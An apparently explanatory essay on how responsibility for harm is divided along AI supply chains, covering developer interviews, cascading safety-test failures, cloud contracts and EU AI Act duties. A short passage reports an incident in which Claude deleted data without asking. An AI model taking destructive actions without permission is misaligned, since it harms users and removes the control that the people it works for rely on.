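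| Place in the chain | What he worked on | Who he thought should deal with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Far from users | A general method for improving models | Whoever applies the method |
| In the middle | Demonstrations of machine translation | The client who puts a translator into service |
| Close to users | Virtual reality software for defence companies | Colleagues who deal with customers |

One interviewee compared this kind of general-purpose work to making a machine that makes pipes, which someone else might turn into gun barrels. The interviewee said, "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." The translation engineer also didn't take full responsibility for flaws in the open-source framework he had built on. Widder and Nafus thought he was stating what seemed to him a plain fact, not making excuses.

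They connect this attitude to the modular design that Parnas recommended. These developers had come to think about how other people use their work the way programmers think about the inside of a module.

The same thing happened inside companies. One developer said he didn't think about responsible AI because nobody had given him time to. A researcher who talked to customers thought he might be better placed than an engineer to fill in the ethics assessment, but it wasn't his role. Another team gave the paperwork to a contractor.

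Some interviewees did act. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a system that finds faces into one that identifies people. An engineer whose client wanted to track garment workers watched the client's videos and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. This fits the inspection model, because she had to watch the videos for her job, so inspecting took her almost no extra effort. She may have been the only person on the team who watched them. Publicity had a similar effect on another company, which cancelled a contract after the press reported what the customer was doing with its software, because the bad press had given the company a share of the loss.

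Widder and Nafus published their first version two months before ChatGPT came out, and many of their interviewees built models and frameworks rather than products that use an AI API. Newer work hasn't replaced their study, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still relies on its interviews for the point that developers take responsibility only for the parts they directly control.

Two industry meetings on software security provide more recent but thinner evidence. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that participants agreed unanimously that securing the supply chain for language models should be a priority. One participant noted that verifying that a downloaded model came from its named publisher was still an open problem. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that, a year later, participants said organizations found it hard to choose trustworthy outside models, and teams often relied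 on company agreements and their own internal checks.

People who attend a security summit probably worry about security more than most developers do, and it is easy to agree that something should be a priority. In the password experiments, many students said they would have done better for a real employer, but freelancers who thought they had one did only slightly better than the students when nobody mentioned security. Interviews are better evidence of what people think their job is than of what they do. A researcher could study how developers handle refusals, for example, by searching public code for programs that call Anthropic's API and counting how many read the field that marks a refusal.

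### Testing the parts and testing the whole

The internal checks that summit participants mentioned are hard to do well because an AI product usually combines software from several companies. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that each company can see only a step or two along the chain, a limit they call the accountability horizon. The provider doesn't know what all its customers' products are for, and the customers don't know how the provider trained and tested the model. Assessing a risk takes both kinds of knowledge, so in many cases nobody can do it reliably. And because providers keep updating their models, a customer's assessment can go out of date without the customer noticing.

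In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh apply this argument to safety tests. They imagine a company that offers its staff a mental health chatbot. An employee types, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's classifier labels all of this a crisis, so the system sends the model an intervention plan. The model writes a reply that would suit a person in crisis, and the company files a formal report about someone who was only having a stressful day.

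Testing the model alone would find nothing wrong, because the model responded sensibly to its input. Testing the whole chatbot might reveal the false alarm but not which part caused it. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to follow a request from one part to the next.

Instructions can also interfere with one another. The provider, the company that hosts the model and the application's developer can each add a system prompt, which is text that the model reads before the user's message. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organization can see only the prompts it wrote. Suppose the provider instructs the model to be cautious about medicines, and the developer instructs it to give exact doses. The developer gets vague answers and may spend days rewriting her own prompt because she can't see the provider's.

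These examples are invented, and neither paper measures how often such combinations cause harm. The PocketOS deletion is a real example. A safety test of Claude could have revealed that the model sometimes deletes things without asking, but not how Railway's API and backups worked. Afterwards, each party could reasonably blame the others. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment, and notes that companies rarely keep records good enough to trace where a failure began.

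No provider can test every configuration its customers might use. Four filters with five settings each allow 625 combinations before any customer adds a prompt or a tool. A developer has to test only the combination she uses, which is a good argument for testing by developers. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes a method for this, but warns that it could shift the burden of testing away from the companies that build the models.

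### How aircraft makers divide the work

Dividing responsibility isn't careless in itself. Aircraft makers buy their engines from other companies, and flying is extremely safe. The person who designs a fuel pump doesn't have to think about the landing gear. Seen this way, most of the people Widder and Nafus interviewed were behaving sensibly. The developer of a translation demo can't foresee everything that people will translate, and a checklist that asks everyone to consider everything will mostly produce paperwork. Widder and Nafus also criticize such checklists, which they say assume knowledge and control that developers don't have.

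In the aircraft industry, regulators certify an engine and then certify the aircraft that uses it. The engine's maker needs approval for any major change to the design. When a part turns out to be dangerous, the regulator orders every airline that uses it to inspect or repair it. So someone is responsible for the combination as well as the parts, and the people who depend on a part learn when it changes or has a fault. AI providers and their customers divide the work much as engine and aircraft makers do, but a provider can change a filter while thousands of products are running on it.

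Other industries needed prompting to build these connections. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Nike at first denied responsibility for conditions in the factories that made its shoes, because subcontractors ran them.

Widder and Nafus suggest three approaches. Companies could keep their modules but pass along a document about each model, with everyone in the supply chain adding what they know. Customers could ask their suppliers harder questions and write the answers into contracts, as buyers of physical goods commonly do. Or developers could give up general-purpose modules and build each system with the people it will affect. One team that took this last approach met community health workers every week for 19 months to create a single patient form. For a developer using an AI API, the second option looks the most practical, because a single contract clause could require the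 provider to announce changes to its filters.

### What contracts promise

Cloud companies publish a "shared responsibility model" that divides duties between them and their customers. In AWS's version, AWS handles "security of the cloud", meaning the buildings, the machines and the software that runs them. The customer handles "security in the cloud", which includes its data, passwords and permissions.

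The division is useful, but some problems involve both parties. Capital One had misconfigured its firewall, and in 2020 an American banking regulator fined it $80 million. But AWS had designed the metadata service that gave an intruder credentials, and only AWS could redesign it.

Responsibility for a safety filter can also be split between the customer and the provider. A customer who uses guardrails on Amazon Bedrock chooses which ones to apply and how strict they should be, while AWS trains and updates the classifiers that decide what counts as harmful. The shared responsibility model assigns the classifiers to AWS but doesn't require it to tell anyone about an update, or to mark an answer that came from a different model.

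Providers' terms of use are more detailed, and mostly cover what the customer must do or avoid. Anthropic's, for example, ban customers from building competing models. Cobbe and colleagues report that companies selling AI services reserve the right to change or withdraw them at will, and disclaim liability for what happens when people use them. Smaller customers have to accept a standard contract or go elsewhere.

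These clauses weaken the case for leaving a default to the provider. In the inspection model, a provider has a financial reason to inspect a default only if it bears some of the loss, and disclaiming liability reduces its share. Concern for its reputation can replace that incentive, as when Anthropic reversed its policy on Fable 5, but only for decisions the public hears about.

In data protection law, AI providers usually describe themselves as "processors", which only follow the customer's instructions and have few duties. The EU's highest court has repeatedly held that what a company actually does outweighs what the contract calls it. But this helps only if someone takes the provider to court or persuades a regulator to investigate.

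So if a developer learns about a change, it is usually because the provider chose to tell her. Google listed the new default for Gemini's filters in its settings guide, and Anthropic's API names the model that answered. Either company could stop disclosing this information under terms like those Cobbe and colleagues describe.

By contrast, a developer who downloads a model's weights has a copy that nobody can change without her knowledge, but she has to supply any filter herself. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) suggests that policymakers consider how a system is released when they decide who should deal with its harms, and this difference illustrates why.

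### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives downstream developers a right to some information. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model, such as GPT, Gemini or Claude, must write documentation for companies that want to build on the model, and keep that documentation up to date. It must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

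An annex lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant for, the provider's acceptable use policy, the formats of inputs and outputs, and information about the training data. Safety filters, their default settings and fallbacks aren't on the list. A filter is a separate classifier, so a provider could argue that it isn't part of the model. A regulator could reply that nobody can understand a model's limitations without knowing which requests will never reach it. The regulator's argument seems better, but the Act doesn't settle the question.

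Even on the generous reading, Article 53 would cover only policies. Google would have to document that Gemini's filters are now off by default, which it already does, but the article sets no notice period for such a change. Anthropic would have to disclose that it weakened some of Fable's answers, which it also did. The article would not require a provider to mark which answers it weakened or which requests went to a fallback.

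A voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, adds that a provider should answer downstream companies' requests for further information about a model, normally within 14 days. This helps a developer who already suspects something.

These duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on sale by then have until August 2027. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine that large could make a large provider check its documentation carefully, even if its customers never check it.

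Article 25 goes further, but only for uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. A small company that builds a résumé screener on a general-purpose chatbot legally becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to meet the requirements for one. Cobbe and colleagues objected to this rule in the draft Act because it made companies answer for training and testing they had no way to see.

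The final version kept the rule but also requires the original provider to cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system. A sentence in its terms may therefore be enough to end that duty. Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts, setting out what information and help the maker needs. The agreement could require notice of every change to a filter or fallback, but the small company would have to think of asking for this, and a large provider would have to depart from its standard contract.

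Article 25 was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, while leaving the Article 53 duties in force. The delay makes little difference to most products built on an AI API, because they aren't high-risk and Article 25 wouldn't cover them.

Better disclosure can solve only part of the problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company that uses AI may not know about a risk that arose further up the supply chain. The supplier may be keeping it confidential, the supplier may not have noticed it, or it may arise only when several companies' parts work together. A duty to share information deals with the first but not with a risk that nobody has found, such as the combination of a token with broad permissions and an API that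 deletes immediately.

The paper proposes that the company using the AI should remain primarily responsible, but that the law should also hold others accountable based on what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. By that standard, a provider would be accountable for loosening a filter without telling anyone, and a developer for saving an empty reply that the API had marked as a refusal.
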